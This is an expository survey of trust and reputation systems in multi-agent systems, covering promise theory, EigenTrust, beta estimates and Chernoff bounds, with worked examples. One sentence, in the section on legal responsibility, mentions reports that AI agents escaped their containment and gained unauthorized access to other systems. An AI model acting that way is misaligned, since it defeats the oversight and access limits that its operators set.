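# Trust Systems versus Reputation Systems in Multi-Agent Systems

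## How one agent can judge whether to rely on another

Trust systems and reputation systems are methods that help an agent decide whether to depend on another agent. In computer science, an agent is a program that makes its own choices on behalf of a person or an organisation. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that must interact to reach their goals. They may trade goods, share files, rent out computing power or hire each other for tasks. At some point one agent has to act first, by paying or handing over work, without knowing whether the other will do its part.

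Suppose a buyer agent, A, needs a supplier. Supplier B has made A ten promises and kept eight. Supplier D is a stranger to A. Another agent, C, offers A a report on each supplier. A is the relying agent, which must decide whether to rely on a supplier. B and D are the targets A is judging, and C is a witness. A promise is an agent's own declaration of what it will do, and it can be implicit. For example, a supplier that lists a part at a price implies that it will ship the part to whoever pays.

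A can check B's promises by recording what B promised to do and what B then did, and form its own expectation from that record. A method for doing this is a trust system. A can also draw on what other agents believe about B and D, and a method for collecting, combining and spreading such evaluations is a reputation system. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2009), which uses a formal notation for promises, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines trust as one agent's expectation that a promise will be kept, and reputation as a valuation that one agent communicates to another. Usage varies, and surveys have classified the same model both as a trust system and as a reputation system. Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* uses "trust system" for software that follows chains of trust from agent to agent, which is closer to a reputation system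 as defined here.

### Strangers in an open system

A firm that wrote every agent in its system could program B to deliver, but nobody has that control in an open system. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) notes that the agents belong to different owners, so each is most plausibly designed to maximise its own gain. They also differ in ability and policy, and they come and go as they please. An agent can sell shoddy goods, leave once it is paid, and rejoin under another name with a clean record. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) identifies the agents' unknown intentions as the main feature of an open system. A newcomer is worst off because it starts with no information about any other agent, as *DISARM* (2014), a paper on a reputation model for open systems, points out.

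Cryptography solves part of this problem. A digital signature lets A confirm that an offer came from B and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show whether B will ship. Jøsang attributes the remaining problem to a reversal of roles. Conventional security protects the owner of a resource from outsiders, whereas A needs protection from the party offering the resource. A dishonest supplier can pass every identity check with its own genuine key, and its conduct may not even be illegal where it operates. Following a 1996 paper by Rasmusson and Jansson, Jøsang calls authentication and access control "hard security" and social control, which includes reputation systems, "soft security".

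If agent B has kept eight promises out of ten, that record helps agent A judge B only if A is dealing with the same agent that kept them. *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) cites an argument by Friedman and Resnick that agents have an incentive to misbehave where pseudonyms are easy to change, because a bad record stays with the old name.

Sometimes a central authority can enforce agents' promises. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir describe an institutional approach in which such an authority watches the agents and punishes violations. It can check whether an act was permissible, forbidden or obligatory, but it can't fully judge whether a deal went well, because that depends partly on what A wanted from it. Careful rules of interaction also leave gaps. Ramchurn and colleagues note that bidders in an English auction call out their bids in public, so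 the auctioneer can't tamper with them, but the auctioneer can't get the bidders to reveal what the goods are worth to them.

A could also verify everything B does, if it had the resources. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a paper on promises between people and machines, treats trust as an economic matter because an agent that mistrusts a promise takes on the work of monitoring it. On this account, A first decides whether B's history is good enough to deal with B at all, and then how often to check B's progress. The more A trusts B, the less often it checks, which saves effort.

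### Trust as a probability

*Can we trust trust* (1988), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, gives a definition of trust that computer scientists often quote. It defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform a particular action. The first agent holds this expectation before it can monitor the action, if it ever can, and in a situation where the other's action affects what the first agent should do.

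Under this definition, buyer A's trust in supplier B is a number between 0 and 1. Another buyer with different experiences can reasonably hold a different number for the same supplier. The number applies to one kind of action, so high trust in B to deliver bolts on time is no guide to whether B can design a gearbox. A also has to commit itself, for instance by paying, before it sees what B does. If A could inspect the goods before paying, it would need much less trust. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a model for agents that work under contract, adopts the definition almost unchanged. Ramchurn and colleagues instead define trust as the belief that the other party will do what it says even though it has a chance to gain by defecting.

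Jøsang distinguishes reliability trust, which is Gambetta's probability, from decision trust, which is the willingness to depend on something in a given situation. His example is an old, fraying rope at a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire if there were no other way out, even though their opinion of the rope is the same in both cases. Likewise, a probability of 0.8 may be plenty when A is ordering a box of screws but far too low when A is ordering a part without which a factory stops.

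Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, think a probability alone leaves out most of what matters. They see trust as a set of beliefs about the other agent's competence, willingness and goals, and the probability as only a consequence of those beliefs. Suppose B broke two of its ten promises, either because it lacked the right machinery or because a better-paying customer came along. Its record is the same in both cases, but A should order simpler parts in the first and write a penalty into the contract in the second. Castelfranchi and Falcone also concede that if trust were only subjective probability, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the word adds nothing to economics and should be dropped.

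This objection seems correct if the number is treated as the whole of trust, but it is weaker if the number is only a summary, which is what most designers have settled for. Of the 25 models that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir tabulate, 21 are purely numerical.

### Where the evidence comes from

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, following an earlier survey by Sabater and Sierra, sort A's possible evidence by its source:

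- **Own dealings.** B kept eight of its ten promises to A.
- **Own observation.** A watches B deliver to some other buyer, or fail to, with no stake of its own in the deal.
- **Witness reports.** C gives A its account of B and of D.
- **Position in a social network.** A knows who deals with whom and draws a conclusion. D might be the regular partner of a firm that A already trusts.
- **Prejudice.** A knows only what sort of agent D is, and judges D by the group.

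When A has nothing else to go on, it falls back on "prejudice", a term that has no negative sense here. Jøsang cites a study by Tadelis in which a member of a group starts with a reputation inherited from the group. Better evidence can displace prejudice. *MITRA* (2012), a general scheme for describing how trust information flows among agents, gives the example of an agent that believes the members of some group are usually untrustworthy but still trusts one member it knows well.

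Sociologists often measure an agent's standing by its centrality in a network, roughly how well connected it is to others who are themselves well connected. Mui and colleagues object that such scores are usually global and ignore context, so a supplier at the centre of the trade in bolts gets the same score when A is shopping for motors.

Most models use own dealings, witness reports or both.

### What A learns from its own record and from C

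A's best evidence about B is its own record, because A observed the events directly and judged them by its own standard. In that record, the share of promises B kept is 0.8. The beta estimate is 0.75, because it adds one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one to keep a short record from counting too much.

But A had to risk something in every deal on its record, and B let it down twice. *DISARM* notes that an agent relying only on its own dealings needs a long time to reach a satisfactory estimate. The record is also narrow, because an agent may perform one service well and another badly. Teacy and colleagues therefore recommend assessing each kind of obligation separately. A also has no record of any dealings with D.

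An agent that has no experience of D can ask C for a report, which takes only a message. According to Teacy and colleagues, for the report to be exactly as good as the agent's own experience, D must behave the same way towards everybody, C must report accurately and truthfully, and C and the relying agent must agree on what counts as a success. The agent can't safely assume any of this. D may save its best service for C, a large customer. C may praise D because the two are partners, or criticize D to keep D's output for itself. C may count a delivery that came a day late as a promise kept. C may also stay silent, since a self-interested agent may not want to use its resources to inform others.

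The report is even weaker if C never dealt with D and is only repeating what it heard. Bergstra and Burgess compare reputation to a rumour that spreads like an epidemic and may change each time it is passed on, so one source can produce several reputations along different paths. Jøsang worries that opinions may depend on one another or form loops. For example, if C got its opinion of D from another agent, and A hears from that agent too, A counts one experience twice. He proposes that agents pass on only what they know first hand.

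Before A can use C's report on D, it has to decide whether to rely on C. Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, which here would be trust in D to supply parts, from referral trust, which would be trust in C to recommend a supplier. The distinction matters because an excellent supplier can be a poor judge of other suppliers. C has also reported on B, which A knows, so A can do what a trust system does and check C's report against its own experience. If C's account of B is close to A's own figure of eight in ten, A has some reason to believe C about D. If C describes B as a cheat that never delivers, either C is a bad witness or B treats C much worse than it treats A, and a single comparison can't show which.

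The two kinds of information can also conflict. Jøsang gives the examples "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation". The second makes sense when the speaker has private knowledge that outweighs the reputation. He writes that personal experience typically carries more weight than referrals, which matter most when there is no personal experience.

If A stops buying from B, B loses one customer, but B may lose many if A also reports its experience to other agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral for its good behaviour. It also describes how designers can build a rating system to reveal something specific, such as whether an agent kept its past bargains. Such a system shares the results of checking agents' promises, which helps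 to explain why software so often combines promise-checking with reputation.

### Rival meanings of "reputation"

On trust there is rough agreement, at least among people who build numerical models. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, still define it as a belief about the probability that another party will act as expected, nearly forty years after Gambetta. "Reputation" is another matter, and the word has at least these meanings:

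- Bergstra and Burgess apply it to any valuation of an agent's behaviour that one agent passes to another, including how much fuel the agent uses.
- For Mui and colleagues it is the perception that an agent creates, through its past actions, about its intentions and norms.
- Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, whose cognitive theory underlies a program called Repage, mean a belief about what others say of a target, which the holder of the belief need not share.
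- In the donation game, where players choose whether to help one another at a cost to themselves, it is the good or bad standing that a player's acts earn under a social norm.
- Resnick and Zeckhauser, in their study of the auction site eBay, treat it as a function of the positive and non-positive ratings that a trader has accumulated.
- Sociologists who study networks often mean an agent's centrality.
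- To the game theorists Kreps and Wilson it is something a firm acquires early, such as a name for toughness, to discourage later rivals from entering its market.
- Wu and Konstantinidis mean the collective perception of an entity's trustworthiness, which people form from public ratings, reviews and referrals.

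## Bergstra and Burgess's promise theory: trust as an expectation, reputation as a message

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to describe CFEngine, his software for managing large numbers of computers. Each computer running CFEngine maintains itself according to a policy, without taking orders from a central controller. Burgess thought the usual language of commands and obligations fitted such machines badly, because one independent agent can't make another do anything. An agent can only declare what it will do itself. In 2006 he and Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, used this idea to define trust and reputation, in a paper they posted in 2009.

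### Promises, types and scope

For Bergstra and Burgess, a promise has a promiser, one or more promisees, and a body that states its content. The body contains a type, which identifies the kind of promise (such as "deliver bolts"), and often a constraint, which expresses a quantity (such as "within two days").

The scope of a promise is the set of agents that know about it. If supplier B privately tells buyer A that it will deliver the bolts within two days, only A and B are in scope. An outsider may see the bolts arrive on the third day without knowing that B is late. An agent can therefore form trust in a promise only if it knows of the promise or can infer it. Many ordinary promises can be inferred. For example, a person who logs in to a computer system implicitly promises not to steal from it, because everyone who takes part in a society with laws makes that promise.

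An exchange needs two promises, one to provide a service and one to use it. For example, B promises to supply bolts and A promises to take them. If B promises bolts on condition that its machine is free, Bergstra and Burgess don't count this as a full promise unless B also promises that the machine will be free.

### A separate expectation for each type of promise

A's trust in B is A's own estimate of the probability that B will keep a given promise. This is close to Gambetta's definition, with a promise in place of an action. Bergstra and Burgess prefer promises because an action happens at one moment, which makes it unclear what trust in the action means before or after that moment. A promise lasts, and A can judge from its content what would count as success.

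A holds a separate number for each type of promise. If A has no evidence about one type, it may start from B's record on other types. Bergstra and Burgess call this "transference of evidence" and admit that one can easily question whether it is rational.

Naming the promise also clears up vague statements of trust. "I trust my computer to give the right answer" could refer to an implicit promise by the machine or to a promise by the company that wrote the software. The difference matters after a wrong answer, when the user has to decide whether to replace the machine or avoid the company. Trust in a cryptographic key is even vaguer, because it could rest on the key's implicit promise to be authentic, on a certifying agency's promise that the key is authentic, or only on the agency's promise to check the key when asked.

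Suppose A trusts B at 0.9 to deliver on time and at 0.7 to send the right size, and the two outcomes are independent. If A needs both, it should expect success with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If either is enough, the probability is 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.97. Bergstra and Burgess let A decide which combination fits its needs, or whether to combine the numbers at all.

### Why reports don't travel well

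Bergstra and Burgess count any valuation that one agent passes to another as a reputation. A reputation system could therefore hold a lot of information about D's wealth or kindness without giving A much reason to expect its bolts on time.

Even a report about reliability raises the question of whether trust is transitive, that is, whether A should trust D because A trusts C and C trusts D. Promises aren't transitive. If D promises A next-day delivery and A promises the same to its own customer, D hasn't promised the customer anything.

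Bergstra and Burgess think it is far from rational for A to trust D just because C does, since A has received no evidence about D. They suggest instead that if A trusts C to inform it about C's dealings with D, and C trusts D to keep a promise to C, then A can trust D to keep that promise to C. A still has to guess how D will treat A.

In a longer chain, every link needs a promise to pass the valuation on and another to use it. Each agent agrees to trust only the agent before it. The agents in the middle aren't obliged to pass on the correct value, and A can't solve this by asking them to promise accuracy, because an unreliable agent can lie about that too.

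The alternative is to limit chains to one link, so that each agent hears the valuation from its source. This requires either a central party that everyone trusts or a direct link between every pair of agents, which means 4,950 links for 100 agents. Even a central party doesn't remove the need for reputation. Bergstra and Burgess argue that users' belief in the legitimacy of the authorities that certify identities on computer networks generally rests on rumours.

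### Borrowed trust

Suppose C reports that D keeps its promises with probability 0.9, and A trusts C's reports at 0.8. Bergstra and Burgess offer a rule that A could adopt, which is to multiply its trust in the reporter by the value reported:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The 0.9 is the figure C sent, which may differ from the one C privately holds.

The result looks reasonable, but the rule goes wrong when A doubts the reporter. If A trusts C's reports at only 0.5 and C gives D a score of 0.9, the product is 0.45, so a favorable report leaves A expecting D to fail more often than not. If A considers C's reports worthless, the product is 0 and A becomes certain that D will fail, although a worthless report should not change A's opinion. The rule also makes criticism harsher when A doubts the reporter. If C gives D a score of 0.2 and A trusts C at 0.5, A ends up at 0.1.

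The rule treats A's doubts about C as evidence against D, when they should only make A less certain about D. Bergstra and Burgess require the expectation that D will do something and the expectation that it won't to add up to 1. C's report implies expectations of 0.9 and 0.1. Applying the rule to both multiplies them by 0.8, giving 0.72 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the probability that C's report is unreliable, in which case A doesn't know what D will do.

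One repair is to fill the gap with what A believed before it heard from C. If A's earlier expectation was 0.5, its new expectation is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82. If A only half trusted C's reports, the result would be 0.7, and if A did not trust them at all, it would stay at 0.5. This repair assumes that an unreliable report carries no information. But a witness that reliably said the opposite of the truth would be informative, and models such as TRAVOS use past experience to estimate how informative a witness's reports are.

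The error also grows along a chain. If a score of 0.9 passes through four honest witnesses, and each recipient trusts the one before it at 0.8, the rule reduces it to 0.37. Bergstra and Burgess stress that no agent has to adopt the rule.

### Adding a report to one's own experience

A has its own record of B, so it needs a way to combine that record with a report. Bergstra and Burgess take a weighted average. If A's own value is 0.8 with a weight of 3, and C reports 0.4 with a weight of 1, the new value is:

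(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / (3 + 1) = 0.7

They remark that this is "indistinguishable from a Bayesian update", which revises a belief in light of evidence using the rules of probability. That is true in a special case. Suppose A has seen B keep eleven promises and break two. With one imaginary promise of each kind added, the beta estimate is 12/15, or 0.8. C has separately seen B keep two promises and break three, a rate of 0.4. If A adds C's cases to its own, the beta estimate becomes 14/20, or 0.7. The weighted average with weights of 3 and 1 is also 0.7, because 15 and 5 are in the same ratio.

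They agree only because the weights match the amount of evidence behind each number, and a bare report of 0.4 doesn't include that amount. If C's figure came from 200 kept promises out of 500, the combined estimate would be 212/515, or about 0.41. Bergstra and Burgess point out in an appendix that a probability omits the size of the sample behind it. An agent that doesn't know the sample sizes has to guess the weights.

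The weights must also change over time. After the update above, A's own value is based on 20 cases, so the next report should count for less. If A keeps using weights of 3 and 1, the latest report always makes up a quarter of its opinion, however many cases A has already counted. That might be sensible if B's conduct keeps changing, but it isn't the Bayesian calculation for a supplier with a steady rate.

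The remark fails altogether if A is judging a yes-or-no question, such as whether D is honest. Suppose A and C both start at even odds, see separate evidence, and each become 80% sure that D is honest. Any weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. But each body of evidence favours honesty by four to one, so together they favour it by sixteen to one, which would make a Bayesian 94% sure. The appendix gives Bayes's formula for a hypothesis of this kind and describes the weighted average as having the same form, which isn't correct in general.

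### Community trust

Bergstra and Burgess also ask which agents a whole community trusts most. They imagine that every agent publishes its trust in every other agent, for one type of promise, and they arrange the numbers in a trust matrix. Here is a matrix for three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 receive 0.8 from each of the others and agent 3 receives 0.4:

| Agent giving the rating | Trust in 1 | Trust in 2 | Trust in 3 |
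|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | – | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |

An agent's community trust depends on the ratings it receives, and a rating counts for more if it comes from an agent with a high score. Each score therefore depends on the others, so the scores are found by repeated calculation. Every agent starts with a score of 1. In the first round, agents 1 and 2 each collect 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and agent 3 collects 0.8. After rescaling so that the highest score is 1, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.5. In the next round, agent 3's ratings count for half as much, so agents 1 and 2 each collect 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Agent 3 again collects 0.8, which rescales to 0.667. Further rounds give agent 3 scores of 0.6 and 0.625, and the three scores settle at 1, 1 and 0.618.

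This final list is the principal eigenvector of the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, which means that another round of voting would only multiply every score by the same number. Without the exchange, the same calculation ranks agents by how trusting they are, and agent 3 comes first because it gives 0.8 to both of the others.

The scores rank the agents, but they aren't probabilities of keeping a promise. No agent expects agents 1 and 2 to keep every promise, yet both score 1. Agent 3 scores 0.618, although everyone who rated it expects it to keep only 40% of its promises. Halving every number in the table would not change the scores, so a community of dishonest agents can produce the same scores as a community of honest ones.

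Bergstra and Burgess give an example with eight agents, three of which promise to pay their bills. Agent 8 scores 1, agent 7 scores 0.65 and agent 6 scores 0.55. The other five score 0 because they only sell, so nobody has had to judge whether they pay. If agent 8 leaves, agent 7 ranks first and agent 6 rises to 0.91, although nobody's conduct has changed. A score of 0 also gives an agent no voting weight, so the five sellers' ratings don't affect the buyers' scores, even though the sellers know whether the buyers paid.

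*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) uses a calculation of this family to try to reduce downloads of fake files in networks where users share files directly with one another. Each user's computer, or peer, rates the peers it has downloaded from. According to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of network measures, the algorithm replaces negative ratings with zero and then divides each peer's ratings by their total, so that every peer gives out the same amount of trust. Repeated voting then produces one global score for each peer. In the version that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes, each round also mixes in a fixed share of the starting scores.

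EigenTrust scores add up to 1, so they measure how a peer compares with the others rather than the probability that it will send a genuine file. Without the fixed share, the three agents in the table would get 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. In a network of a thousand equally reliable peers, each would score 0.001 whether they all always sent genuine files or usually sent fakes. *Absolute Trust* (2016) tries to let users compare any two peers' scores directly. It averages the ratings a peer receives, giving more weight to those from trusted peers, and then adjusts the average for the raters' standing.

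Researchers disagree about what such a calculation assumes. *Extending Eigentrust with the Max-Plus Algebra* (2019) says EigenTrust assumes that trust is transitive, because it computes one agent's trust in a stranger from the trust of agents in between. Bergstra and Burgess maintain that their calculation assumes no transitivity and is only a vote. They have a point, because it doesn't require A to adopt the community's score as its own expectation. But the vote gives more weight to agents that keep their promises. This makes sense only if those agents are also better judges of others, and an agent that keeps its promises may not know which others do.

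### Trust as policy

Bergstra and Burgess conclude that trust is "merely an expression of policy" and therefore fundamentally ad hoc. A has to choose how much weight to give C, whether to forgive a failure, and what starting value to give a stranger, which could be 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on A's temperament. One policy they list, "damnation", treats an agent as completely untrustworthy after a single broken promise. B kept eight promises out of ten, so its trust value under this policy is 0, compared with a beta estimate of 0.75.

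They also think agents may reasonably ignore reputations, because chains of reports are so uncertain. A trust system can then work without any reputation system, though A would know nothing about a newcomer like D until it risked dealing with D.

The conclusion seems right for short records but too strong for long ones. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each add two imaginary promises to a supplier's record, which the optimist counts as kept and the pessimist as broken. If the supplier then makes one real promise and keeps it, the optimist's estimate is 1 and the pessimist's is 0.33. If it makes a hundred and keeps eighty, the estimates are 0.80 and 0.78, so the starting value hardly matters. The starting value matters most when A has little experience of its own, which is also when A most needs other agents' reports.

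### How the account changed

Bergstra and Burgess began to divide trust into parts in *A static theory of promises* (2008). The "strength" of a promise is how strongly an observer expects the promiser to keep it. It combines general trust in the promiser, trust in the promiser for that type of promise, and the credibility of the promise itself. Different observers can assign different strengths to the same promise.

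Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, treat a promise as credible if an agent of the promiser's kind could keep it. A person's promise to fly like a bird isn't credible, however trustworthy the person is. Their longest example concerns a driver whose parking card stops working after a fault at a car park. Control-room staff let him out and agree to register his exit, but the card still shows him as inside. He eventually learns that they can open the barrier but can't update the card. From then on he disregards their promises about cards without thinking worse of them. Separating credibility from trustworthiness partly answers Castelfranchi and Falcone's complaint that a single probability doesn't distinguish unable agents from unwilling ones.

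The 2014 paper also replaces probabilities with a scale from −2 (strong distrust) to 2 (strong trust), where 0 is neutral. A user installs a program on a consultant's recommendation only if the user's trust in the consultant is above 0. Suppose trust starts at 1 and the first recommended program fails. Trust drops to 0, the user refuses the next program, and the consultant can't regain trust by giving good advice. If another recommended program succeeds first, trust rises to 2 and the failure lowers it only to 1, so the user accepts the next program, which works. The outcome therefore depends on the order of successes and failures, whereas a beta estimate depends only on how many of each there are.

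Bergstra and Burgess also redefine reputation as the distribution of trust in an agent across a community. Communication spreads changes in that distribution. For example, a user who is neutral about a consultant can ask a colleague for a recommendation. A colleague whose trust is 2 moves the user to 1, but a colleague at 1 leaves the user at 0, so only the strongest recommendation persuades the user to install anything. A colleague at −2 moves the user to −1, and a colleague at −1 or 0 will probably decline to answer. This rule discounts each report by one step towards neutral, which avoids the flaw in the 2006 multiplication rule, where every doubtful report moved towards certain failure.

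Burgess's more recent work concentrates on the effort that checking takes. *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes* (Burgess and Dunbar, 2024) treats trust as a way to save attention. Robin Dunbar is an Oxford psychologist known for the hypothesis that brain size limits the size of social groups. Their model has two parts, "trustworthiness", which summarizes an agent's past reliability, and "kinetic trust", which is how little attention others give that agent. They derive a distribution of group sizes from the limits on attention, and it agrees well with data on groups of Wikipedia users. This is evidence that attention limits group size, but it doesn't test whether anyone's expectations about promises were accurate.

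*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* turns the cost of checking into a formula. The rate at which A checks on B is

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

Here V_S is A's assessment of B's promise, V_R is a benchmark that A sets by assessing its own side of the exchange, "risk" is the shortfall A will tolerate, and ρ is a scaling constant for how involved A is. If ρ is 2 and A tolerates no risk, a shortfall of 0.25 gives a checking rate of 0.5, and a shortfall of 1 gives a rate of 1, so quadrupling the shortfall doubles the rate. Burgess bases the square root on an analogy with kinetic energy rather than on a comparison between the effort of checking and the harm from a missed failure, so the exact shape of the curve is still a conjecture.

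These papers change the meanings of the words. What the 2006 paper called trust is now mostly "trustworthiness", and Burgess allows it to include reputation that A has learned by hearsay. Reputation is therefore one input to A's expectation, along with evidence from A's own checks.

In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess (2026) adds a test of honesty. An honest agent is at least as likely to do something if it has promised to do it as if it hasn't, while a dishonest agent may be less likely to. The test separates honesty from reliability. A supplier that delivers on time in 80% of cases, whether or not it has promised to, is fairly reliable, but its promises don't help A predict whether it will deliver on time.

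*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies promise theory to legal responsibility. It dates from August 2026 and followed reports that AI agents had escaped their containment and gained unauthorized access to other systems. Burgess again measures an agent's trustworthiness by its record on a specific promise, as assessed by the agent that receives the service. When a provider breaks a promise, the client can watch it more closely or switch to another provider. The argument relies on his Downstream Principle, which holds that the receiver of an offer decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that choice. For example, if a software tool gives an AI agent false results, the agent is responsible for rejecting them.

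By the same reasoning, A would be responsible for its choice if it bought from D on C's word and D never delivered. This seems harsh on A if C was its only source of information. Burgess acknowledges in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that an agent often has no obvious alternative to the provider it depends on, and he expects the agent to accept the risk in that case.

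## Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt's model: reputation as perceived intentions and norms

Bergstra and Burgess leave agent A to choose how to weigh its own record against a report from C. In January 2002, four years earlier, Lik Mui and Mojdeh Mohtashemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Ari Halberstadt presented a paper in which they tried to derive such weights from statistics. They complained that earlier models either didn't distinguish trust from reputation or didn't explain how an agent gets from one to the other. They defined both words and gave formulas to connect them.

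### Two definitions of reputation

Mui and colleagues first define reputation as a "perception that an agent creates through past actions about its intentions and norms". They take the word "norm" from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who uses it for a rule of thumb that people follow for moral reasons. By this definition, supplier B's reputation is what others think about its aims and the rules it follows.

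In the next sentence, they call reputation a "social quantity". An agent calculates it from what B did and from what others observed in an "embedded social network", a term they credit to the sociologist Mark Granovetter. The network here is the set of agents that A asks about B. Another buyer would ask different agents, so B can have a different reputation with each buyer. In an earlier memo, *Ratings in Distributed Systems*, Mui, Mohtashemi and colleagues (2001) explain why this might be useful. An expert on French cooking learns little from a cookbook's three-star average on Amazon, because most of the people who rated it aren't experts.

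Measuring reputation in the first sense requires finding out what other agents believe about B's motives. People can answer a questionnaire, but software agents would each need a model of why B acts as it does. They could build one by comparing how B acts in different circumstances, for example when a better-paying customer turns up and when none does. Measuring reputation in the second sense requires only a record of what B did in each encounter and who reported it.

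The two measures can disagree because, as Castelfranchi and Falcone objected, a single number doesn't show whether an agent is unable or unwilling. If a flood stops two of B's deliveries and every buyer knows this, B's score falls but the buyers' opinion of its intentions doesn't. If B always delivers, but only because its contracts carry heavy penalties, its record is better than anyone's opinion of its intentions.

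The measures agree if the other agents know nothing about B except its record and treat that record as a sign of B's intentions. Mui and colleagues in effect assume this. They define reputation mathematically as the likelihood that B will reciprocate A's actions, and they interpret a low likelihood as a low intention to reciprocate.

The wording of the first definition also varies. The 2001 memo and Mui's (2002) dissertation, *Computational Models of Trust and Reputation*, define reputation as the perception that one agent *has* of another's intentions and norms. A perception that B creates sounds like something B takes from one buyer to the next, but a perception that A has of B is A's opinion, which A could form without speaking to anyone. Conte and Paolucci would call that opinion an image.

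### How trust, reputation and reciprocity affect one another

Mui and colleagues define trust as one agent's subjective expectation about another's future behaviour, "based on the history of their encounters". They start from Gambetta's definition but replace "probability" with "expectation" to stress that trust summarizes past dealings. Trust therefore involves two agents, whereas reputation depends on everyone the first agent asks about the second.

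Read strictly, this definition rules out trusting the stranger D on C's word, because A and D have had no encounters. But Mui and colleagues let A's history of B include encounters that A only observed, and they mention hearsay as another source. In his dissertation, Mui drops the reference to past encounters from the definition.

Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt then connect trust and reputation to reciprocity, which they define as the mutual exchange of deeds, including revenge. The idea comes from a 1998 address by Ostrom. If B's reputation rises among the agents A asks, A trusts B more and is more likely to return B's favours. Returning more favours raises A's own reputation, which leads B to trust A more and return more of A's favours. This raises B's reputation again. A fall at any step has the opposite effect.

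The paper gives a formula only for the step from reputation to trust, so it offers no way to predict how far such a spiral would go or whether it would settle. Mui and colleagues also note that agents can use reputation to discipline cheats only where they are encouraged to spread it.

Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt measure reciprocity as the share of encounters in which both agents cooperate or both defect. If A pays in all ten deals and B ships in eight, reciprocity is 0.8. Retaliation therefore raises the score, and forgiveness lowers it. Mui considers the objection that Gandhi or Christ would get a low reputation for cooperating with people who had wronged them. He replies that reputation depends on who is judging, and that to a follower of Christ, turning the other cheek is the proper way to reciprocate. This answer works only if each group of agents can decide for itself what counts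 as reciprocating, but the formula counts only matching actions.

### The beta estimate

For the calculation, Mui and colleagues assume that A always cooperates, for instance by paying, and wants to know how often B will cooperate. Each encounter counts as 1 if B cooperates, which in the running example means keeping its promise, and 0 if it doesn't. Mui and colleagues use θ for the true rate at which B cooperates with A, and call it B's reputation in A's eyes. A can't observe θ.

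Suppose B has cooperated p times in n encounters. If the encounters are independent and θ stays the same, the probability of that particular sequence is

θ^p × (1 − θ)^(n − p)

For eight kept promises out of ten, the likelihood is 0.0067 if θ is 0.8 and 0.00098 if θ is 0.5. B's record is therefore about seven times as probable with a true rate of 0.8 as with a true rate of 0.5.

A also needs a starting opinion about θ. Mui and colleagues express it as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to

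θ^(c₁ − 1) × (1 − θ)^(c₂ − 1)

The constants c₁ and c₂ set the curve's shape. For complete strangers, both are 1, so the curve is flat and A considers every rate equally plausible.

To update this opinion, A multiplies the starting curve by the probability of B's record and rescales the result. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the new curve is also a beta distribution. Its constants are c₁ + p and c₂ + n − p, or 9 and 3 for B. The average of the new curve is

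(c₁ + p) / (c₁ + c₂ + n) = (1 + 8) / (1 + 1 + 10) = 9/12 = 0.75

This average is A's trust in B. It is also the probability that B will cooperate next time, because it weights each possible rate by how plausible A now finds it.

The curve also shows how sure A can be. After eight kept promises out of ten, the curve's standard deviation is 0.12. If B had kept eighty out of a hundred, the estimate would be 0.79 and the standard deviation only 0.04. An agent that passed on the two constants and its starting values would therefore show how much evidence it had, which Bergstra and Burgess's bare probabilities omit.

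The flat starting curve gives every newcomer an estimate of 0.5. If B's estimate falls below that, B gains by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Mui describes an alternative by Zacharia and Maes, who give newcomers the lowest possible score so that nobody has a reason to discard an old identity, but this makes an honest newcomer look as bad as the worst cheat.

### How many encounters are enough

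Mui and colleagues use a different tool to decide when an estimate is reliable. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the observed share of successes in m independent trials is far from the true rate. The chance of an error of ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2mε²)

A chooses the largest error it will accept, ε, and the largest chance of exceeding it, δ. Setting the expression to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

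m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If A wants to be within 0.1 of the true rate with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.02, or about 184.4, so A needs 185 encounters. Halving the permitted error to 0.05 raises the number to 738. With only ten encounters, the bound guarantees only that the observed share is within 0.43 of the true rate, so B's true rate could be as low as 0.37.

The bound of 185 encounters is conservative because it holds whatever the true rate is. The usual bell-curve approximation requires only about 97 encounters for the same error and confidence, even when θ is 0.5, the hardest rate to estimate. Few buyers will deal with a supplier even 97 times before forming an opinion of it.

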